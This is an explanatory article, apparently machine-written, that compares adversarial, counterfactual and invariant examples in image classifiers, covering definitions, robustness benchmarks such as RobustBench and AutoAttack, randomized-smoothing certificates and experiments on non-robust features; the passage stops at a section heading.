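# Adversarial, counterfactual and invariant examples: where human and model decision boundaries differ

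## The two boundaries and the five kinds of input

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, to one of a fixed set of classes. Adversarial, counterfactual and invariant examples are inputs that a researcher or an attacker has altered, usually slightly. They differ in how the alteration affects the classifier's output and the class a person would assign. Adversarial examples appeared in the literature first. Papers from 2013 onward described images that a neural network misclassified after changes too slight for a person to notice. Later demonstrations used physical objects. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) mentions a 3-D printed turtle that was classified as a rifle and a sticker that was classified as a toaster. Counterfactual explanations developed separately, as a way to tell people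 refused a loan by an algorithm what would have had to be different. Invariance-based examples are newer. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term for inputs whose content has changed so much that a person would pick another class, but for which the network's output stays the same.

These strands of work have separate vocabularies, but one picture covers them all.

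### Two ways of dividing the same space

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a 784-dimensional space. This input space contains every possible image of that size. A classifier assigns a class to each point, and its decision boundary is the surface where the assigned class changes. Nearly all of the images in the space look like static and depict nothing. The classifier assigns them a class too, but as Freiesleben points out, there is little reason to trust it so far from the training data.

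People also divide the input space into classes, but some inputs belong to none. The human label of an input is the class that people agree it belongs to, and papers call the source of this label the oracle or the ground truth. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) write it as a function O that returns a class, or the symbol ⊥ if nobody could sensibly label the input. To find the human labels, they showed digit images to 40 people and counted an altered digit as having a new label only if at least 70% agreed on what it now was. A stricter or looser threshold would have put the human boundary in a slightly different place.

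This makes the model's boundary easier to locate than the human one. Anyone with access to a model can query it as often as they like and compute which way its boundary lies, but the human boundary has to be estimated from surveys, one answer at a time. This difference causes much of the confusion in the published definitions, because researchers who can't keep querying O tend to replace it with a distance.

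They measure the distance from a reference input, an original that people and the model label alike. Around it lies a norm ball, which is the set of all inputs within some chosen distance. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual family of measures:

‖x − y‖ₚ = (|x₁ − y₁|ᵖ + … + |xₘ − yₘ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2, this is straight-line distance (ℓ2). As p grows without limit, it approaches the largest change to any single coordinate (ℓ∞), so an ℓ∞ ball around an image contains every version in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than the ball's radius. A related measure, ℓ0, counts how many coordinates have changed.

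### A worked example

Suppose each input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and there are two classes, plus and minus. People label an input plus when x₁ > 0 and ignore x₂. The model outputs plus when x₁ + 2x₂ > 0, so it gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁. The reference input is (1, 1), which both people and the model label plus. A changed version of this input can be one of five kinds.

| Kind | Does the human label change? | Does the model's answer change? | Example | x₁ | x₁ + 2x₂ |
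|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locally robust | no | no | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 2 |
| Adversarial | no | yes | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| Invariant | yes | no | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual | yes | yes, to the same new class | (−1, −0.5) | −1 | −2 |
| Uncertain | people disagree about the label | or the model's top classes almost tie | (0.05, −0.02) | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Moving from (1, 1) to (1, −1) changes only x₂, which people ignore, yet the model's sum drops from 3 to −1 and its answer flips. The model is too sensitive to an irrelevant input. Moving to (−1, 1) instead changes only x₁, the only input people use, but the sum drops just to 1, so the model's answer stays positive. Here the model isn't sensitive enough. At (−1, −0.5) the model's answer and people's answer both change to minus, but this doesn't prove that they change for the same reason. Of the total drop of 5 in the model's sum, 2 came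 from x₁ and 3 from x₂, and without the change in x₂ the model's answer would not have flipped.

The uncertain row covers inputs close to a boundary, whichever side they fall on. For example, (0.05, −0.02) lies 0.05 from the human boundary and less than 0.005 from the model's. It is on the plus side of both, which would make it locally robust, but a real panel of people would probably split on a case that close. Uncertain inputs form a band along each boundary, and the two bands need not coincide. People would split over (0, 1), even though the model's sum there is 2, far from its boundary at 0. At (1, −0.5) the sum is exactly 0, but people would not hesitate. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes a method for generating images near classifiers' boundaries, based on the hypothesis that the bands overlap and people will find these images ambiguous too. Handwritten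 digits were a hard case because people agree about them so readily.

The shortest path from (1, 1) to the model's boundary meets it at a right angle and has length (1 + 2·1)/√(1² + 2²) = 3/√5, or about 1.34. It ends at (0.4, −0.2), where people still see a plus because x₁ is 0.4. The smallest change that flips the model's answer goes just past that point, so it is adversarial. As an explanation of the model's answer, this change would be accurate about the model, even though any person would still call the changed input a plus.

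The human boundary is nearer, with its closest point at (0, 1), a distance of 1. A tool that checked the model's behaviour around the reference input could correctly certify that the model's answer stays the same everywhere within 1.34. The certified ball would include (−0.2, 1), which is 1.2 away. People label this point minus, but the model labels it plus, so the model makes an error there even though the certificate is correct. Machine-learning researchers call the distance from an input to the model's boundary the input's margin, and they usually want it to be large. *Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off* (2025) cites studies in which models that overfit, fitting even the noise in their training data, have smaller margins on average. In this example, with a larger margin, the certified ball would only include more invariant inputs.

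As the ball grows from radius 0, all the inputs in it are locally robust at first, except for uncertain ones near its edge as it approaches a boundary. Invariant inputs appear once the radius passes 1, adversarial ones at 1.34, and counterfactual ones at 1.41, the distance to the point (0, 0) where the two boundaries cross. This order depends on the reference input and the norm. From (1, 0), the model's boundary is 0.45 away and the human boundary is 1 away, so adversarial inputs appear first. Under ℓ∞, both boundaries are exactly 1 away from (1, 1), so the ball in which the model never changes its answer contains no invariant inputs.

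### Formal definitions of the two failures

Tramèr and colleagues call the two ways of going wrong sensitivity and invariance adversarial examples. Let f be the classifier, O the human labelling, and x a reference input with O(x) = f(x) = y. For a radius ε:

- A sensitivity adversarial example is an input x′ such that f(x′) ≠ f(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.
- An invariance adversarial example is an input x′ such that f(x′) = f(x), O(x′) ≠ O(x), O(x′) ≠ ⊥ and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

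The definition of sensitivity does not include O(x′). Instead, it assumes that no change within ε alters the human label. When this assumption holds, the ball contains no invariance examples, and the two failures are separate. In the worked example, it holds for any radius below 1. When ε is 2.5, the input (−1, −0.5) meets the definition of a sensitivity adversarial example, even though the model's label for it matches the human label. Tramèr and colleagues define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that moves x into another human class. Their main finding is that training a model to resist sensitivity attacks can make it more vulnerable to invariance attacks.

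The bound on invariance examples has a different purpose, which is to keep the definition from being trivial to satisfy. Without it, any unaltered picture of another digit that the model misclassifies as an 8 would count as an invariance example for a picture of an 8. Jacobsen and colleagues defined the term in 2018 with no bound on the size of the change. They also allowed a stricter kind of match, in which the two inputs produce identical values at some layer inside the network and therefore the same answer.

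They also observed that an input is adversarial or invariant only relative to a reference input, which is easy to forget when all the inputs lie inside one small ball. Relative to (1, 1), the point (1, −1) is adversarial, because people still label it plus and the model has switched to minus. Relative to (−1, −1), which people and the model both label minus, the same mistake makes the point invariant, because people have switched to plus and the model has stayed at minus.

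A year later, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, included the human label in both definitions, so that a perturbation-based example (their name for the sensitivity type) must satisfy O(x′) = O(x). They also considered an extreme case, a classifier that returns the same class for every input. No change to the input alters its output, so it is perfectly robust in the narrow sense, but every input that people would put in a different class is an invariant example. They argued that the term "adversarial example" had come to cover several distinct shortcomings, and called for precise definitions to distinguish them.

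### Cases that fit none of the rows

With three or more classes, the human label and the model's label can both change and still disagree. Suppose an alteration turns a 3 into what people read as a 5, while the model's answer changes from 3 to 8. The input isn't counterfactual, since the new classes differ, and it isn't adversarial, since the human label has changed, though published definitions disagree on the second point. Freiesleben counts an input as adversarial if it is close to the reference, gets a different answer from the model, and that answer is wrong, so this one qualifies. It also meets Jacobsen and colleagues' 2018 definition but not the 2019 one, which requires the human label to stay the same. The model is wrong under any of these definitions. Whether it was too sensitive or not sensitive enough seems to have no good answer, because its label should have changed, but to 5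 rather than 8.

The table is harder to apply when the model gets the reference input wrong. For example, people label (1, −1) plus, but the model labels it minus. Raising x₂ to −0.4 leaves the human label unchanged and raises the model's sum from −1 to 0.2, which makes its answer correct. Under a literal reading of the table, this input would count as adversarial. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020) call such inputs hypocritical examples and warn that someone could doctor test images in this way to help a poor model pass an inspection. They tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. The accuracy of a network trained on data with 90% noisy labels rose from 9.8%, about what guessing would give, to 100%. Even a simple untrained network with random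 weights went from 8.56% to 99.56%.

O returns ⊥ when an input has no true label, which Freiesleben says can happen because experts dispute the label or because the input is too unrealistic to have one. Disputed inputs belong to the uncertain type, but the table has no row for meaningless scribbles. If someone alters a 3 until it is a scribble and the model still returns 3, it is unclear whether the model has failed. Tramèr and colleagues exclude this case from the invariance type by requiring O(x′) ≠ ⊥. Freiesleben excludes scribbles from the adversarial type, arguing that an input with no correct class cannot be misclassified. Neither definition covers a confident answer to a scribble, although most users of a digit reader would want to know about it.

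### Other meanings of the same words

Some authors define "adversarial" without reference to human judgment. Izza and Marques-Silva call an input adversarial if it lies within ε of the reference and the model gives it a different answer. At ε = 2.5, this includes the counterfactual input (−1, −0.5). Their "local robustness" also depends only on the model. A classifier is locally robust at a reference input if its answer is constant throughout the ball around that input. The example model has this property at (1, 1) for a radius of 1.3, even though the ball contains invariant inputs. "Robust at radius 1.3" is a better name for this property, and leaves "locally robust" for a changed input that people and the model both label as before.

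The term "counterfactual" is even more confusing. In the literature on explanations, it means the closest input that gets a different answer from the model, and Freiesleben states explicitly that the true label plays no part. A counterfactual explanation for (1, 1) would be the point just past (0.4, −0.2), which is an adversarial input. Researchers have disputed since 2017 whether such explanations are simply adversarial examples under another name, and the terms are still unsettled. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) defines adversarial examples by imperceptibility rather than misclassification, and *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024) also distinguishes the two by whether a person can perceive and understand the change. Both tests make the toaster sticker hard to classify, because anyone can see it.

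In causal inference, a counterfactual is instead the value that something would have taken if one of its causes had been different. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) lists causal inference as one use of the word within machine learning, beside explanation, fairness auditing and recourse, which is advice on how to obtain a better decision. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) combine the terms "counterfactual" and "invariant" in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. They take a variable Z that should not influence a prediction, such as the cuisine named in a restaurant review, and write X(z) for the review as it would have read had Z been z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. For example, swapping "Mexican" for "Indian" in a phrase about tasty food should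 not change the predicted sentiment. This kind of invariance is desirable in a model. As long as Z does not affect the human label either, changes to Z produce locally robust inputs and no adversarial ones.

Software testing also uses "invariance" for a desirable property. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a toolkit for testing language models. Its invariance tests make an edit that should preserve the label, and the model fails if its prediction changes. Google's commercial sentiment model failed 20.8% of the tests that swapped one place name for another in tweets about airlines. Each failure is an adversarial input in the table's sense, although no adversary was involved. The table's invariant inputs appear in CheckList's directional tests, where the edit should change the answer. For example, two duplicate questions about Donald Trump stop being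 duplicates if the name in one is changed to John Green. A version of the language model BERT trained to spot duplicate questions failed 35.1% of the tests that changed a name in one question of a pair.

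## Locally robust inputs: the CIFAR-10 robustness benchmark

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that dates from 2020, is the usual test of whether the inputs around a photograph are locally robust. It ranks models by robust accuracy, the percentage of CIFAR-10 test photographs they label correctly when an attacker can shift each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. The test set has 10,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, so each one has 3,072 pixel values, and the altered versions available to the attacker form an ℓ∞ ball around it. In late 2020 the leaderboard listed an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy on the unaltered ("clean") photographs and 0.00% robust accuracy.

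Nobody asks people about the attacked photographs. The score simply assumes that no change within the ball alters the human label.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters, θ, to lower its average loss L, a number that rises as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst input in each ball instead. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the objective as a minimum over a maximum:

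min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a photograph, y is its label, δ is the change to its pixel values, and E is the average over the training data. Finding the true maximum is impractical for a large network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from a random change δ inside the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
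3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, each round replaces δ with proj(δ + α·sign(∇L)), where "proj" pulls δ back within the limit. Bartoldson and colleagues used ten rounds with α = 2/255. A pixel value that started unchanged and moved in the same direction each time would reach the limit after four rounds. A training step with this procedure takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

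The label y stays fixed while the photograph changes, which is harmless only if the ball is small enough that a person's answer would stay the same. In the earlier two-coordinate example, where people look only at the sign of x₁, PGD starting from (1, 1) with an ℓ∞ limit of 1.1 lowers both coordinates to −0.1. The model's answer flips to minus, and so would a person's. Adversarial training would still penalise the model for this answer and push it back towards plus.

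### Testing with four attacks

PGD can also test a trained model, but a weak attack overestimates the model's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated robustness estimates to PGD's fixed step size and its usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, so PGD can't use it to choose a direction. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant can cause this rounding without changing any of its answers. For one CIFAR-10 model, Croce and Hein got a much more accurate estimate by dividing the output scores by a constant.

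Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- **APGD-CE** is PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but it halves its step when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
- **Targeted APGD-DLR** aims the same search at nine wrong classes in turn. Its loss compares the correct class's score with a rival's and divides by a difference between scores, so rescaling has no effect.
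- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries to the model.

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the model as failing if any of them succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. One network had a robust accuracy of 89.48% under APGD-CE alone and 0.00% under all four attacks. Another had 58.13% under FAB alone and 0.26% under all four.

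Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack only as a minimal test. Finding one adversarial input proves that a model isn't robust around a photograph, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is, since a better search might succeed. In a typical case, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that its own training method scored 51.31% against 50 rounds of PGD and 42.43% against AutoAttack. Stronger ensembles also miss some adversarial inputs. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares a new attack that alters only a few pixels with the standard ensemble for that setting. Across 13 CIFAR-10 set-ups, the new attack succeeded on 455 photographs where the ensemble failed, and the ensemble succeeded on 263 where the new attack failed. *RobustBench*, the leaderboard's paper, invites outsiders to submit attacks tailored to particular models,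 especially where AutoAttack may have overestimated robustness.

### Proving robustness with random noise

A proof, called a certificate, can rule out every adversarial input within a given radius of an image, including those that no attack has found. Some methods check this whole region exactly, but as of 2019 they could not handle large networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoids this problem by certifying a smoothed version of the network instead of the network itself.

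They start with any base classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g from it. To label an input x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, repeats this many times, and returns the class that f gives most often. Suppose that under this noise f returns its top class with probability at least pA and each other class with probability at most pB. Then g's answer stays the same at every point within a straight-line distance R of x, where

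R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a normally distributed quantity has a 90% chance of falling below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The proof finds the worst-case base classifier. Among all classifiers that return the top class 90% of the time around x, the one whose probability of returning it falls fastest as x moves has a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. After a move of length d, that probability is Φ(1.28 − d/σ). It is 75% at d = 0.3 and 50% at d = 0.64, where g could switch to another class. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone, because the worst-case classifier is consistent with them.

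On a CIFAR-10 photograph with pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.64 covers a change of about 3/255 to all 3,072 values at once. The benchmark allows each value to change by up to 8/255, which is a straight-line (ℓ2) distance of 1.74 if every value changes by the full amount. The certificate therefore doesn't establish whether the model's prediction holds for most of the changes the benchmark allows.

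The certified radius can also be wrong by chance, because nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on pA, then set pB to 1 minus that bound. The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large. The guarantee applies only to g, not to f used without the noise. Smoothing also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 was right on 67% of clean photographs and certifiably right on 49%. For a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%. As in the two-coordinate example, a certified digit classifier can keep its answer while the digit itself changes.

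Izza and Marques-Silva argue that efforts to certify robustness are futile, but their argument does not apply to the certificates that smoothing gives. They formalise the definition from Cohen and colleagues as a requirement that no two inputs within a fixed distance ε of each other get different answers. No classifier that uses more than one class can meet this requirement, because two inputs on opposite sides of its boundary can be arbitrarily close together. Smoothing certifies only that the smoothed classifier g gives the same answer within a radius R of a particular input x, and R shrinks to zero as x approaches g's boundary. Because no such classifier can be robust at a fixed distance around every input, a robustness score can only describe the neighbourhoods of particular photographs.

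### The record and its cost

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model labels 93.6% of photographs correctly without an attack and 75.28% under AutoAttack, so the attack can make it mislabel about 18 more photographs in every 100.

Progress has slowed. A 2018 network that helped establish PGD training scores 44.04%, and the best model in late 2020 scored 65.87%. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024 with a larger network and 500 million training images, mostly synthetic. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) set the current record by adding a filter to that network without retraining it. When a value inside the network is close to its average, the filter replaces it with the average, which removes small disturbances. This also gives gradient-based attacks less gradient information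 to use, so the gradient-free Square Attack is a particularly useful check on this model.

The record appears to have stood since then, as the newest models on the CIFAR-10 list date from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first, but its comparison does not include the filtered version. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) reported 50.45% for a small network trained with a fast form of adversarial training, which is strong for fast methods but far below the record.

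Bunzel is mainly interested in how much accuracy robust models lose on clean photographs. The table gives averages for each of the four tracks, with the gaps in percentage points.

| Track and attack limit | Robust models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same or similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.59 |
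| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 |

The last column is the fairer estimate of how much accuracy robust models lose, because the best ordinary models often have better architectures. It is still rough, since for about half of the models Bunzel found no published score for an ordinary network of the same design and used a related one. With exact matches only, the average gaps range from 4.0 to 14.0 points. Two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, by 0.40 and 0.39 points, but robust models are less accurate on average on every track.

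### What people see in the attacked photographs

It may be a mistake to judge a score of 75.28% against a target of 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 networks and fitted formulas that predict robustness from a network's size and the amount and quality of its training data. The predicted accuracy levels off at about 90%, even with unlimited computing power. To find out why, they looked at the photographs their best network failed on.

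There were 2,629 of these photographs. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions, marking each guess as low or high confidence, and later labelled the clean versions. GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, was the fourth rater of the attacked versions. The team called a photograph valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. 1,902 photographs were valid and 727 were invalid, meaning that the attack had apparently stopped people from reliably giving the original label.

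Bartoldson and colleagues describe 39% of the invalid photographs, about 280, as deceptive because most participants made the same wrong choice as the network. In these cases, the attack seems to have produced counterfactual inputs, although it was meant to produce adversarial ones. The other invalid photographs are ambiguous, with no clearly visible object. The sorting is imperfect because the network had mislabelled roughly 630 of the 2,629 photographs before any attack, and those don't qualify as reference inputs.

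The estimate of human accuracy is partly measured and partly assumed. The three people gave the original label to an average of about 1,675 of the 2,629 photographs, or 64%. Bartoldson and colleagues assume that people would label the other 7,371 attacked photographs correctly, as the network did. That gives (7,371 + 1,675)/10,000, or 90.46%, close to the accuracy at which their formulas flatten out.

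The match is suggestive, but the estimate could be off in either direction. Nobody showed the 7,371 photographs to people, who might have disagreed with some of the labels. On the other hand, the attack can't have caused all of the raters' errors. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked photographs than on the clean ones, which implies that they got 11% to 15% of the clean ones wrong, depending on whether the 25% is in percentage points or relative. Errors at that rate would account for 3 or 4 of the 9.5 points missing from the human score. Three raters from the research team are also too few to settle where the human boundary lies.

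Even so, the deceptive photographs are a problem for anyone aiming at 100%. A perfect score requires a model to return the original label everywhere in every ball, but the ball around each of these 280 or so photographs contains a picture that most of the raters put in another class. If a model kept the original label for that picture, the picture would be an invariant input, and the benchmark would count the model's mistake as correct. If only the deceptive cases count, the highest sensible score is about 97% rather than 90%. It isn't clear what a model ought to answer for the ambiguous ones.

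Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the 727 invalid photographs from the test, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. But they checked only the photographs that the network got wrong, so removing them could only raise its score. Some of the 7,371 apparent successes may be invariant inputs. Invalid images can also arise during training. In one of their examples, the ten-step attack used in training turned a horse into an image that people could take for either a horse or a dog, and the network was still trained to label it a horse.

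### Distance and natural variation

Sensor noise and measurement errors also change inputs, but they don't seek out the worst direction. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, consider an insurer whose model has rejected a customer. If the customer challenges the decision, the insurer would like to show that slightly different data would have led to the same answer. An earlier proposal was to measure the distance to the nearest input with a different answer. Scher and Trügler argue that this is not enough, and recommend estimating the probability that a realistic error would leave the prediction unchanged:

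robustness at x = 1 − P( f(x + x′) ≠ f(x) )

Here x′ is a random error, drawn from a distribution that an expert chooses for that particular input.

The direction of the errors matters even when the boundary is straight. In the two-coordinate example, the model's sum x₁ + 2x₂ has to fall by 3 from its value at (1, 1) to change the answer. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 causes this 0.13% of the time if it affects only x₁ and 6.7% of the time if it affects only x₂, although the distance to the boundary is 1.34 in both cases.

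How often noise changes a model's prediction also depends on the boundary's shape. If an input is one standard deviation from a flat boundary, noise will carry it across about 16% of the time. Adding a second boundary at the same distance on the opposite side doubles this to 32%, although the nearest boundary is no closer. Robust accuracy doesn't capture this kind of difference either, because one adversarial input anywhere in the ball counts the same as thousands. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) therefore also reports adversarial sparsity, the average distance to the attackable points in the ball.

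Scher and Trügler compared the two measures on a small set of iris flowers and on radar readings of the ionosphere, drawing 10,000 random errors for each test input. The measures ranked some inputs differently, so an insurer using distance to choose cases for human review could pick the wrong ones. How closely the measures agreed depended on the assumed size of the errors. For inputs already far from the boundary, extra distance made almost no difference to the probability of a changed answer.

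They consider their sampling method suitable only for inputs with few dimensions, because the space around a photograph is too large to explore. That seems too pessimistic, since estimating a single probability doesn't require exploring the whole space. Cohen and colleagues estimate such a probability, pA, for full-size ImageNet photographs. Describing the distribution of errors in photographs is harder. Gaussian noise is easy to sample, but fog, motion blur and a change of camera are not Gaussian, and a probability calculated from the wrong distribution could be as misleading as a distance.

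## Adversarial inputs: training a classifier on images with wrong labels

Random noise is a poor way to find adversarial inputs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added so much Gaussian noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, yet a classifier still got 51% right. They then searched for changes chosen to make the classifier fail. These were about one-sixteenth as large and left the digits easy to read, but reduced accuracy to 0%.

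Their search started from an image x and a wrong class l, and looked for the change r that minimised

c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

while keeping every pixel value in its valid range. The first term keeps the change small, and the second pushes the network towards class l. They tried different values of c to find a small change that produced the wrong class. On AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, an average distortion of less than 2/255 was enough to turn a range of photographs into "ostrich".

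Some of these changes also fooled other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained a network on each. Digits altered to fool the first network fooled the second 5.9% of the time. Enlarging the changes by about 40% raised this to 43%, while random noise of the same size caused an error rate of 2.7%. The two networks made some of the same mistakes despite having no training images in common, so it is hard to explain each mistake as an accident of one network's training.

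### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

J is the training loss. The method amounts to PGD with a single step, which moves every pixel value by the full limit ε.

They explained its success with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n inputs and the average size of a weight is m, moving every input by ε in the worst direction changes the score by ε·m·n. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values. With an average weight size of 0.01 and a shift of 8/255, the score moves by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, although each pixel value contributes only about 0.0003. If the shifts had random signs, most of them would cancel and the score would typically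 move by about 0.017, so random noise rarely causes the errors that an attack of the same size causes.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because engineers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, their method made a simple linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of the altered digits. A deep network made of linear pieces misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Changes of this size are easy to see. Kamberov, in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, points out that people can readily tell most known adversarial examples from the originals. These examples still count as adversarial as long as people give them the same label as the originals.

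The linear account could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, a direction that fools one should fool another. When the deep network and the linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. But the account doesn't explain why training produces those weights.

### Two altered training sets

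Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a classifier often learns these weights because the patterns that attacks exploit predict the class.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every input. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

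For example, suppose a faint texture measures +0.1 in every cat photograph and −0.1 in every dog photograph, while ear shape measures +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Either feature sorts the photographs perfectly, so ordinary training does not push a network to use ear shape rather than texture. But an attacker who can shift each measurement by 0.2 can give a cat the texture of a dog, while only lowering its ear-shape measurement to 0.8.

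To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They took an adversarially trained, or robust, network and recorded the values in its last internal layer for each training photograph. They then adjusted the pixels of another, randomly chosen training photograph over 1,000 steps until the network produced nearly the same values for it, and gave the result the first photograph's label. Since the starting photograph had nothing to do with that label, only the patterns the robust network used should still predict it. They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they built a second set using an ordinary network instead of the robust one.

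| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Under attack, ℓ2 0.25 | Under attack, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images built with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images built with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The last two rows differ only in the training images, so ordinary training does not always produce a fragile network. The new network was still far less robust than the one used to build its training set.

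The second experiment did the opposite and tried to leave only non-robust features for a network to learn from:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training photograph. In one version the choice is random. In the other it is always the next class in the list, so every cat gets the target "deer" and every dog gets "frog".
3. Use PGD to change the photograph, by a straight-line distance of at most 0.5, so that the network assigns it to the target class.
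4. Label the changed photograph with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

A distance of 0.5, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel value by about 2/255. In the next-class version, all the pictures labelled "deer" would look like cats to a person.

The new network labelled 63.3% of the ordinary test photographs correctly after training on the random version, and 43.7% after training on the next-class version. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the correctly labelled originals gave 95.3%. On a subset of ImageNet with nine broad animal classes, the random version gave 87.9% and the next-class version 64.4%.

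The next-class result is lower but more convincing. A network that learned from the visible content of those images would call cats deer and dogs frogs, and would get nearly every test photograph wrong. The new network made this kind of error on only 16.2% of the test photographs. It had learned to recognise real deer from pictures of cats with faint changes added. When Ilyas and colleagues made the changes with an adversarially trained network instead, the network trained on the resulting images learned mostly from their visible content, and 5.8% of its answers were correct while 65.5% were one class off.

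If the changes had exploited only a quirk of the first network, the second would have learned that quirk, which would not have helped it classify unaltered photographs. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the changes contain non-robust features, which predict the label in ordinary photographs although people don't use them. This would also explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained separately on similar data would find the same features. They trained five network designs on the next-class images and found that attacks on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images. This trend fits their account, though five designs are not many.

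### Objections and replies

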